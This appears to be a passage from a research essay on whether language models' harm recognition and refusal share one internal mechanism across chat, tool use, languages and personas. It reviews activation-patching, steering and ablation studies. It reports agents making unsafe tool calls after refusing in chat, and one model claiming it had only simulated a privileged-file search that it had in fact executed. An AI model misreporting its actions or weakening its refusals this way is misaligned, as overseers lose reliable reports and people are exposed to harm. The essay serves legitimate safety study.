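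A second experiment gives better evidence that the agents could still tell many harmful tasks from harmless ones, even though they had mostly stopped refusing. The researchers searched automatically for opening phrases that increased refusals of harmful tasks without preventing benign ones. The best phrases raised refusals by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on code tasks compared with using no phrase, while performance on benign tasks fell by only 1.8%.

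Linear probes gave a similar result. Hahm and colleagues trained them to distinguish harmful from benign tasks, using activations averaged over the whole input. On harmful tasks, the trained agents had low probe scores at the final tokens, just before they acted, while agents with an added phrase had higher scores and refused more. The phrase's words might have raised those scores, but adding the probe's direction to the activations at the final tokens also made agents refuse without the phrase. The results fit the idea that agent training weakens the connection between recognizing harm and refusing but leaves much of the recognition intact.

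These tests used only agent tasks, so they don't show whether refusals in chat fell as much. If they did, agent training would weaken refusal in general and couldn't explain why models refuse less with tools than in chat. Running Rodríguez and colleagues' five versions on the same model before and after agent training would show whether the gap between chat and tools widens, and whether the harm directions and thresholds in the two settings also move further apart.

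## Moving activations from one context into another

Suppose a model refuses less often with tools than in chat because its harm signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Copying the signal from a chat run into the matching tool run, a form of activation patching, should then restore the refusal. This tests for a shared cause more directly than steering usually does, because the size of the change comes from a real run of the model rather than a strength the researcher chose.

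*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of patching. A component is sufficient for a behavior in a given setting if patching its activations into a run that lacks the behavior restores it, and necessary if patching its activations into a run that has the behavior removes the behavior.

### Predicting the result of a swap

An *interchange intervention* tests whether patching changes the output to what a hypothesis predicts, while ordinary patching tests only whether the output changes. Geiger and colleagues developed this method as part of *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with making it practical for large language models.

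For refusal, the simple model could have a single variable $H$, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and refuse whenever $H = 1$, with or without tools. To test whether a language model works this way, researchers

1. choose a source request in chat and a target request with tools;
2. run the language model on both and record the activation that is supposed to carry $H$;
3. work out what the simple model would do with the target request if $H$ had the source's value;
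4. run the target again with the source's activation in place;
5. compare the result with the prediction.

| Source request in chat | Target request with tools | Prediction if both contexts use $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | The model stops calling the tool and refuses |
| Harmless | Harmful | The model stops refusing and calls the tool |
| Harmful | A different harmful request | The model still refuses |
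| Harmless | A different harmless request | The model still calls the tool |

The language model should refuse the harmful requests in both contexts, because the simple model already mispredicts the others. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) defines as how often the patched network and the simple model produce the same output. A patch that always stopped the language model from acting would match half of the predictions in the table, so accuracy has to be well above 50% to support a shared variable. Researchers should also repeat the test with tool runs as the source and chat runs as the target.

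Positions in different prompts are hard to match. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, swapped activations between two uses of the same word. They needed sentence pairs with the word at the same position, and from 190 candidate homonyms they got only 66 to 86 usable pairs per model. A tool prompt can contain pages of descriptions that a chat prompt lacks, so few positions correspond except those at the end. At those positions, the model may already be preparing a sentence or a tool call.

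A successful patch at the end of the prompt may transfer the answer instead of the reason for it. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) reports this problem with copying activations from English multiple-choice questions into other languages. A control patch could also correct the answer, apparently because the activation carried the letter of the right option, so the study counted only the gain over the control. For refusal, a similar control would copy the activation from an unrelated request that the model declined for a harmless reason, such as missing information. If this patch worked equally well, the activation would be carrying the decision to decline rather than a judgment that the request is harmful.

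### Swapping one direction

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything in it, including the topic, the language and whether tools are present. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* calls this a rather crude test for that reason. To transfer only one property, researchers can swap the part of the activation that lies along a direction $r$ of length one:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big[r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\big]\,r.$$

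Let $r$ be (0.6, 0.8), the target activation (1, 2) and the source activation (3, 3). The source minus the target is (2, 1), and its dot product with $r$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The patch therefore adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to the target, which gives (2.2, 3.6). The reading along $r$ rises from 2.2 to 4.2, the same as the source's, whereas ablation would have set it to 0. The part of the target at right angles to $r$ stays the same.

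A property may need more than one direction. *Distributed alignment search*, another method from Geiger and colleagues, learns a subspace from examples of swaps. As *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes it, the method rotates the activation into new coordinates and swaps the first $k$ of them. If the columns of the matrix $R$ are the $k$ directions that define these coordinates, each at right angles to the others and of length one, then

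$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + R R^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}).$$

With $k = 1$ this is the formula for one direction. Training adjusts $R$ until the patched network gives the outputs that the simple causal model predicts.

Training rewards any subspace that produces the right outputs, so a successful patch should be compared with patches that use control subspaces. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) patched a learned subspace to make a model apply a different relation from the one its prompt demonstrated, and this worked in 58.8% of cases. Random subspaces of the same size and subspaces from an unrelated task worked in at most 3.3%, close to the 2.5% baseline.

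### A dispute about subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that a learned subspace can pass such a test without being part of the model's normal mechanism. In a toy version of their argument, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but later layers don't use it. The second would cause a refusal if it rose above 0.5, but it is 0 for every ordinary request, and the model's real refusals come from another component.

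Suppose we now patch from a harmful source (1, 0) into a harmless target (−1, 0) along $r = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is (2, 0), so the patch adds (1, 1) and the result is (0, 1). The second number is now above 0.5 and the model refuses, as the hypothesis of a harm direction predicts. But the patch worked by using the first number, which tracks harm, to activate the second, which normally does nothing.

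In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues reported in real models to how those researchers had trained and evaluated their subspaces. They still thought the examples had advanced the field.

Whoever is right about the definition, the toy example suggests checking a one-direction patch by swapping the whole activation at the same place. The full swap changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and has no effect, because the second number is the same in both runs. If a one-direction patch works where a full swap does not, it probably works by putting the model in a state that it never enters by itself. Directions found by difference in means are also less prone to this problem than learned ones. In the example, the difference in means is (2, 0),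 which has no component along the inactive second number.

### Restoring the chat signal in tool runs

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal signal from chat would make models safer when using tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and legal work, in matched triples that present the same request as ordinary chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Half of the triples are harmful, which gives 384 for each of the five models tested. Fixed rules checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information or skipping a required approval.

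The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. For requests a model had refused in chat, the ordinary tool version led to an unsafe call 10% of the time for Command R 7B, 52% for Qwen3-14B, and somewhere in between for the other models. Only Qwen and Mistral showed a clear increase in this rate under pressure. In one run, Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had only simulated a search for privileged legal files and would not execute it, but it had made the call, which appears in the log.

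The researchers estimated a difference-in-means direction in each model from harmful and benign chat requests. They call it a refusal direction, although it separates requests by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refused. The direction that separates refused from accepted harmful requests was similar, with cosines of 0.69 to 0.86.

With tools, the average reading along the direction fell in all of the five models except Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a lower reading predicted an unsafe call, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86, and Llama had the highest AUROC. The reading can therefore indicate which requests are likely to lead to unsafe calls, even in a model where a weaker signal does not explain the gap between chat and tools.

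Gupta and colleagues then replaced the reading in each tool run with the one from the matching chat run. The table shows what happened to runs that had contained an unsafe call. The last column uses the rates for the whole benchmark to estimate how many of these calls came from requests the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Unsafe calls reverted | Reverted to a safe call | Reverted to no call | Unsafe calls whose chat version the model refused |
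|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 35% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 60% |

The results should be compared with the last column because restoring the chat signal can be expected to restore only the chat behavior. Mistral refused fewer than half of the harmful requests in chat, so even a direction that fully explained its gap should have reverted only about 35% of its unsafe calls. The patch reverted 20%, more than half of the expected share. In Qwen and Llama, it fell much further short. These comparisons are rough because the patching experiment used only some of the prompts, and Llama made unsafe calls on 61% of those, compared with 29% in the full benchmark.

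Gemma's 90% is higher than the hypothesis can explain, because the patch must have stopped many calls for requests that Gemma had been willing to help with in chat. This suggests that the patch suppressed tool use in general. The 90% also comes from only about 39 runs, since Gemma made unsafe calls on just 13% of the patched prompts.

In four of the models, then, the direction is at most a partial cause of the gap. Restoring its chat value should have brought back nearly all of the model's chat refusals if it were the whole cause, and changed little if it had no causal role. Gupta and colleagues report random-direction controls only for ablation in chat, so it is unclear how many calls would have reverted after a patch of the same size along a random direction.

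### Stopping the call or refusing the request

Most of the reverted runs contained no tool call. When a patched model still called a tool, the call was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly governs whether a model acts, and much less how safely it acts.

However, a model that refuses a request should not call the tool. If a model had one aversion to harm in both contexts, a stronger harm signal would make it decline to act rather than search for a safe version of the forbidden action. The experiment still has to test whether the patch stops harmful calls in particular, because the decision to call a tool seems to have its own internal direction. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a localized vector for this decision that transfers across tools, domains and phrasings. A patch could stop calls by disturbing that vector,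 without making the model represent the request as more harmful.

Patching benign runs in the same way would distinguish these possibilities. The closest substitute is the steering experiment, in which Gupta and colleagues added the direction to both harmful and benign runs. Small amounts of steering were somewhat selective. In Qwen, one setting lowered unsafe calls from 54% to 39% of harmful prompts, while tool use on benign prompts fell only from 66% to 63%. In Mistral, a small amount lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% and left benign tool use unchanged. A larger amount removed nearly all of Mistral's unsafe calls but also cut benign tool use from 51% to 5%. So the direction carries some information about harm, but strong steering along it stops Mistral from using tools almost entirely.

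### Checks that the direction failed

If the direction causes refusals in chat, removing it should reduce them. Refusals of harmful requests did fall in three models, from 68% to 33% in Command R, from 49% to 33% in Mistral and from 71% to 59% in Llama. But they rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Removing Gemma's original direction had made most of its output unreadable, so the Gemma result comes from removing a version of the direction without the part that overlaps with the model's average activation.

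Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the single refusal direction, accepted a direction only if removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Only Command R's direction passes this check. In Mistral and Gemma, no layer the researchers considered has a direction that passes. The researchers chose the layer where the harmful and benign averages were farthest apart, which was more than 80% of the way through each model. A large distance between averages doesn't mean later layers use the difference.

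Even the drop in Llama is doubtful. In a related test, removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's refusals from 69% to 62%, while removing the direction of its average activation, which has no particular connection with harm, lowered them to 34%.

Removing the direction from tool runs also gave mixed results. If the direction holds back harmful actions, removing it should increase unsafe calls. This happened clearly only in Command R, where unsafe calls rose from 12% to 18% of harmful prompts. They fell from 46% to 24% in Qwen and from 45% to 36% in Llama.

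Command R therefore provides the best evidence of a shared cause in this study. Removing one direction weakened its refusals in chat and increased its unsafe actions with tools. Restoring the direction's chat value reverted a third of its unsafe calls. Yet its separately estimated chat and tool directions had a cosine of only 0.39, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. From similarity alone, we would have expected a shared cause in those three models instead. Llama's cosine was 0.21, close to the 0.26 that Rodríguez and colleagues found for the same model with different prompts.

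The versions in each matched triple also differ in wording. The tool versions name the tools and ask the model to use them, while the chat versions don't mention tools. The weaker signal could come partly from this difference, and Gupta and colleagues say they can't attribute the remaining failures to tool access in particular. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the request's wording constant and still found fewer refusals with tools, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference in behavior, though it might explain more of the difference in the signal.

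Restoring one reading may also be too small a change. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) found that patching a single position did not restore refusals, but patching several together often did. If refusal with tools also depends on several positions, the fraction of calls that reverted understates how much of the mechanism the two contexts share.

### Moral judgments and non-moral controls

A patch can change a value-relevant answer by changing something more general than the value. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested for this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Each phrase ended with "is morally", and they measured how much more probability the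 model gave to words like "right" than to words like "wrong". They then ran the model on the worse phrase, replacing the output of one attention head with that head's output on the better phrase.

This procedure found heads in every model that change moral answers, but these heads may not be specific to morality. In the base models, 86% to 100% of all heads had larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral pairs, such as pairs about the weather in Paris. However, the neutral pairs also had different endings and answer words. When Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, in the same format, the average effect in one model was only 1.03 times as large for the moral pairs, down from 2.25 times with the neutral ones.

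For the main test, five annotators who did not know the study's purpose checked new pairs, and 227 met the criteria. Some pairs concerned morality, some concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and some involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much of the total effect of all heads came from the ten they had earlier identified as moral, expressed as a share.

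| Comparison | Ratio of the ten heads' shares, with "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs to pairs about other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moral pairs to pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Pairs about other norms to pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.21 |

The "moral" heads accounted for as large a share of the effect for a rude remark or a forgotten tent as for mocking a child. Without "morally" in the prompt, their share was the same for pairs about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, as for pairs about norms, so they were not limited to judging conduct. Switching off the ten heads removed about a fifth of the models' preference for the better version, for both moral and non-moral norms.

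Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general pathway for evaluation. The models do represent which standard applies, since they agreed with the annotators 81% to 92% of the time when asked what a phrase is a matter of. But removing a direction that carries this information, which the researchers did in eight models, reduced the preference on moral pairs by only 2% to 11%. The answers were single words that completed a sentence, so the results may not apply to refusals or to an agent's actions. When the models had to choose between two options instead, the ten heads were clearly important in only about half of the models.

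If a patch changes verdicts about honesty in both English and Spanish, the model may share only a general representation of good and bad between the two languages. To show that it shares a representation of honesty in particular, researchers would also have to patch a control contrast, such as polite versus rude, and find that it changes the verdicts about honesty less.

The experiment also doesn't show that moral and non-moral judgments are interchangeable. Each patch copied a head's output between two versions of the same phrase, never from a moral phrase into one about manners, so the same head could write different things in the two cases. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports such a case: agreement with opinions uses the same positions as agreement with false claims but writes into an orthogonal subspace. The better evidence of common content in Liga and colleagues' study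 is that adding a direction computed from non-moral norms also raised all 14 models' evaluations of moral pairs.

Finding different components is equally inconclusive. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for the connections that five small models use to copy a sequence of tokens, searching separately for common and rare tokens. The two searches found different sets of connections, but so did repeated searches on the same kind of token. Connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and swapping activations between the two conditions showed that the representations were interchangeable. The same methods detected a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules. The split between chat neurons and tool neurons in Rodríguez and colleagues' ablations could therefore be a real difference in mechanism or two selections from one redundant mechanism. Swapping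 the neurons' activations between contexts would help to tell which.

### No full interchange test of a value

No published study appears to have run a full interchange test of a value across contexts. A full test would state a shared variable, swap it in both directions, and include cases where the output should not change. Researchers have done parts of such a test for simpler properties. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) moves the meaning of a word between translation prompts in different languages. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) transfers a subspace for concepts between contexts and compares the result with a transfer within one context, which shows how well the transfer between contexts could be expected to work.

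Gupta and colleagues moved a signal only from chat to tools, and only between versions of the same harmful request. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) copied activations from a question into the matching statement, and the model stopped refusing in all seven cases tested. It does not report the opposite swap, which would have tested whether the statement's activations could make the model refuse the question.

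The closest test of a preference is an experiment by Gilg and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B. They showed the model two tasks in one order, recorded its activations at the token that ends the user's message, and copied them into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. The model switched to the other task in 57% of cases. Patching a single layer changed the choice more than half the time between layers 28 and 34 but almost never at layer 35, so the model had apparently read the choice from this token by then. In a follow-up on 200 orderings, they varied the prompt that received the copied activations.

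| Target prompt | Share of choices that switched |
|---|---|
| Same tasks, opposite order | 84% |
| Same, with the labels "A" and "B" changed to "1" and "2" | 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

Suppose Gemma prefers writing a poem to solving an equation, whichever comes first, and the patch copies the token's activation from a run where the poem is second into a run where it is first. If the token carried only "the poem", the patch would change nothing, because Gemma was already choosing the poem in the target run. If it carried only "the second option", Gemma would switch to the equation. The frequent switches therefore suggest that the token carries the position of the chosen task.

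Position can't fully explain the switching, because it was much less common with unrelated tasks. Gilg and colleagues attribute the difference to a second signal for the identity of the preferred task. But if the model's preference is stable, that signal should make the model keep its original choice when only the order changes. The token may carry position in a form that depends on the tasks, or the unrelated tasks may have produced preferences too strong for the patch to override. Gilg and colleagues describe the evidence as tentative.

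Both runs also used the default assistant, so the experiment does not test whether different personas share a preference, but it could be adapted to do so. Suppose the default assistant chooses a benign task over a harmful one, and Damien Kross, the evil persona, chooses the harmful one. Researchers would keep the tasks in the same order and copy activations from the assistant's run into Kross's. If a shared variable encodes how much the model favors each task, Kross should switch to the benign task, and the opposite patch should make the assistant switch to the harmful one. When both personas prefer the same task, neither patch should change the choice. The patch would have to be applied before the model settles on a position, probably at the task tokens, where steering had its strongest effect. Patching only the preference direction, and then the whole activation, would show whether a successful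 patch had transferred the preference or the entire character.

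## How much a shared feature adds to behavioral agreement

Without a full interchange test of a value, we have to decide how much the partial evidence is worth. A finding supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in two contexts, and its refusals have either one internal cause or several. By Bayes' rule,

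$$\frac{P(\text{one} \mid E)}{P(\text{several} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{one})}{P(\text{several})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{one})}{P(E \mid \text{several})},$$

where $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the calculation. It starts by assuming that refusals in two contexts are equally likely to have one cause or several. Matching refusal rates might have a probability of 0.9 with one cause and 0.6 with several. The second figure is high because developers train models to refuse everywhere, so separate mechanisms would often match too. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability of one cause from 50% to 60%. Researchers then find that removing a single feature reduces refusals in both contexts. If that result has a probability of 0.8 with one cause and 0.2 with several, the odds of one cause rise to 1.5 × 4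 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.2. If unrelated features often pass the same test, and the probability is 0.6 instead, the odds rise only to 2, or a probability of 67%. Researchers can estimate this number by running the test on features that should not count as the value. The attention heads that Liga and colleagues identified as moral mattered just as much for rude remarks as for cruelty, and Nadaf's subspaces for writing style overlapped across domains even more than those for recklessness. For tests like these, 0.6 may be more realistic than 0.2.

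Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the findings are independent given the number of causes, which may not be true. Suppose the test requests in both contexts contain the same blatant words. Those words could make refusal rates match and also activate a keyword feature whose removal disrupts two otherwise separate mechanisms. Among models with several causes, those whose behavior matches would then pass the ablation test more often than the rest. If they pass 40% of the time instead of 20%, the final probability falls from 86% to 75%.

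Repeated behavioral tests are even less independent. The toy models A and B always agree on prose and JSON, so results from another thousand prompts in those formats would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged.

### When behavior and internals point different ways

The original numbers also give a probability of one cause when either test comes out the other way.

| Behavior | Internal cause appears | Probability of one cause | What the combination supports |
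|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Shared | 86% | One trait, with some reason to expect it in new contexts |
| Agrees | Separate | 27% | Multiple realizability, with agreement that may not extend to new contexts |
| Differs | Shared | 50% | One cause that is less active or less influential in one context |
| Differs | Separate | 6% | A different tendency in each context |

Refusal in English and German, where either language's direction controls refusals in both, is the best example of agreement on both counts.

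Refusal rates in English and Tajik differ greatly, but refusal in both languages seems to depend on the same direction. The table's 50% is probably too low here, because it treats different behavior as strong evidence against a common cause, giving it a probability of 0.1 if there is one cause and 0.4 if there are several. A researcher who knows that the model reads Tajik poorly would expect different refusal rates even if the cause is shared. Raising the 0.1 to 0.3 gives 75%.

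The internal result needs the most checking when behavior agrees but the internals look separate. A direction may fail to transfer because researchers estimated it from too few refusals, as probably happened with Bashkir. Two searches for components may also find different parts of one redundant mechanism. A failed test is weaker evidence of separate causes if the test often misses shared ones. If a test detects half of shared causes and wrongly passes 20% of separate ones, a failure lowers the probability of a shared cause from 60% to 48%. If it detected 80% of shared causes, a failure would lower the probability to 27%.

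Llama-3.1-8B in chat and tool use comes closest to differing in both respects. Even there, the model could have one representation of harm and two ways of acting on it, so "one cause" would correctly describe the representation but not how the model acts on it.

### Many explanations of one network

The chance of finding a shared feature by accident also depends on how many features would pass the test. If a network has many internal explanations that pass, researchers may find either one cause or two, depending on which they are looking for.

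*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations of very small networks. One network computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately for the first without the second and the second without the first. These are different algorithms with the same outputs, and we might expect that looking inside the network would show which one it uses.

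The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every circuit (every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output). They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings that predicted the result of every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

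The problem got worse as the networks grew. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to explain why it would.

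For values, this means that an account with one harm feature and an account with two might both pass the usual tests on the same model. Finding a one-feature account shows that such an account is possible. To turn that finding into evidence for one trait, researchers would have to search equally hard for a two-feature account, then test the model on prompts for which the two accounts predict different behavior, such as the prompts mixing prose and JSON that separated models A and B.

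One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts behavior and lets people control it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every model has a unique underlying explanation. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's activations layer by layer, in addition to giving the same outputs. If they are right, there is still a fact about whether there is one cause or two, but the XOR results show that current tests can't identify the true explanation.

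### Mappings that do the work themselves

An interchange test needs a mapping that says which part of the activations carries a variable, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers usually restrict the mapping to directions or sets of directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, provided that

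- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as text prompts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The idea behind the result is that if every prompt produces a distinct activation, a complex enough mapping can identify the prompt, calculate the algorithm's variable and select an activation that leads to the required output. The mapping then implements the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

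The researchers found that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A flexible mapping gave near-perfect interchange accuracy even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task.

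With a flexible enough mapping, a researcher could therefore find a "shared harm variable" for chat and tool use even in an untrained model. A test that always passes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing it would leave the earlier probability at 60%.

This proof doesn't undermine most of the experiments on values, because they use single directions or small subspaces. But these experiments depend on the linear representation hypothesis, so they could miss a cause that the contexts share if a model represents harm nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. However, the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training, so testing a mapping on new content is a good way to catch one that has memorized its examples.

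### Hard tasks and minimal solutions

A theoretical argument also suggests that networks have less freedom than these results imply. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the harder a task is, the fewer efficient networks can perform it, so networks trained separately should develop similar internals. They want to explain why artificial networks trained on tasks such as recognizing objects come to resemble the brain.

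They distinguish two degrees of similarity. Two networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one to one, apart from scale. The theory measures how hard a task is by $m$, the smallest number of units in a layer that any network must use to perform it well. If two such networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then

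$$\text{share of units that match} \geq \frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the earlier layer of the first network. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match units in the other network. A second theorem shows that alignment at the last layer compared spreads backward through the earlier ones.

To conclude that separately trained networks will converge throughout, we need four assumptions:

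- The networks are minimal, with no redundant units.
- The task is hard enough to require most of the units in each layer.
- The networks are already linearly aligned at the last layer compared.
- Their weights avoid an exceptional set on which the theorem fails. Weights drawn at random would almost never fall in this set, but training doesn't choose weights at random.

Yamins and Nayebi say researchers still have to test whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional set. For transformers, they find that linear alignment spreads through the residual stream, while unit-by-unit matches occur only in the feed-forward and attention parts. Most studies of values look for directions in the residual stream, where individual entries need not match.

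Minimality is the most doubtful assumption for language models. Removing Gemma's preference direction left its choices mostly intact, so the model probably has some redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger models keep performing better, so the added capacity is probably useful. A model could use most of its capacity and still have some redundancy in how it computes preferences.

The theory gives some reason to expect a single cause. Toy model C used two harm features to do what A did with one, so it isn't minimal, and models like it should be rare if training favors minimal networks. But refusing harmful requests is a small part of what a language model does, and even if the model's overall task is hard, there may be many ways to handle that part.

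A more basic limitation is that the theorems compare two networks, not two contexts in one network. Every model trained in a certain way might converge on the same solution, and that solution might have one feature for harm in chat and another for harm in tool use. The theorems are also compatible with the XOR results, because two networks with perfectly matching units could each have the same 85 circuits, which would leave the explanation of either network ambiguous.

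### Predicting behavior in a new context

A dispositionalist can accept uncertainty about the internal explanation but still cares how the model behaves in untested contexts. The question is whether an internal feature shared across known contexts predicts behavior in a new one better than past behavior does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this kind of prediction as a goal for the field, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures to generalize remains a significant challenge.

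In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had unequal numbers. A model could therefore get every answer right by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy, so their past behavior could not predict which rule they would follow on strings where the two rules give different answers.

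The two rules disagree about a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't nested. On strings like this, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few judged by the first symbol alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. The models' attention on familiar strings helped predict which rule they would follow. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting violations usually followed the nesting rule, even when the researchers compared only models with the same number of layers. A similar result held for 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions.

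A shared feature, such as these heads, can be good evidence about future behavior without being a shared cause of it. When Li and colleagues made all the heads in a model attend evenly to every earlier token, models with the most common kind of nesting head followed the nesting rule *more* often on the new strings. Those heads had been making the models follow the rule less often. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may develop as side effects of learning the rule.

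The same ablation had large effects on the new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. This is a problem for tests of shared causes, because removing a feature in two known contexts may have little effect even if the model depends on it in a third. The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the results show that internal evidence can predict differences that no amount of testing on familiar inputs would reveal.

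Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B would answer correctly after changes to the prompt, such as typos or a different language. One task asked whether an item's price fell between two bounds. The researchers located an intermediate step of this calculation in the model's activations. For each new question, they copied its activations for that step into questions the model had already answered correctly. If the output changed as the calculation required, they predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly.

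| Method | AUROC, familiar format | AUROC, new currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the intermediate step | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Model's confidence in its first output tokens | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The probe predicted best on familiar questions but did much worse when the currency format changed. Copying the intermediate step gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 altered settings across five tasks. Features that passed interchange tests more often also tended to predict correctness better. Some early-layer features were exceptions, with strong causal effects but little predictive value, since a model may compute an early step properly and still answer incorrectly.

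These results favor causal features, but the parentheses models show that other features can also predict well. The difference may come from what the researchers predicted. Li and colleagues predicted which of many models would follow a rule, and a feature that is a side effect of learning the rule is enough for that. Huang and colleagues predicted when one model would succeed, which depends more directly on whether its usual mechanism works on a particular question. But they predicted correct answers rather than values, and they compared their method with the model's confidence, not with its record in earlier contexts.

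For a value, the closest comparison is the persona experiment by Gilg and colleagues. A probe fitted on one persona predicted another persona's preferences better than the first persona's preferences did. However, the probe had to read activations from the new persona, so it could not have predicted those preferences before anyone ran the model as that persona.

Results from Rodríguez and colleagues allow a rough comparison across eight models. Refusal rates in chat had a correlation of about 0.14 with refusal rates in tool use. The cosine similarity between the chat and tool harm directions predicted tool-use refusal no better, with a correlation of about 0.10, even though it was computed partly from tool-use activations. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

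A proper test for refusal would need many more models and a context held back until the end. Researchers could

1. measure how often each model refuses in several known contexts, such as English chat, German chat and JSON;
2. remove one feature in all of those contexts and record how many refusals disappear in each;
3. use some of the models to fit two predictions of refusal in the new context, such as tool use, one from the known refusal rates alone and one that also uses the ablation results;
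4. compare the errors of the two predictions on the remaining models.

None of the studies of values discussed so far does this, though others may. The models should include some with similar refusal rates in the known contexts, because internal evidence adds the most when behavior doesn't distinguish the models. Researchers should also put as much effort into the behavioral prediction as into the internal one. Ablating features in dozens of models takes time that they could spend testing a wider range of prompts, and a few prompts in an unusual format might reveal as much as the ablation. If they did, a dispositionalist would have little reason to look inside the models, though someone who thinks the inner cause is part of the trait would still want to.
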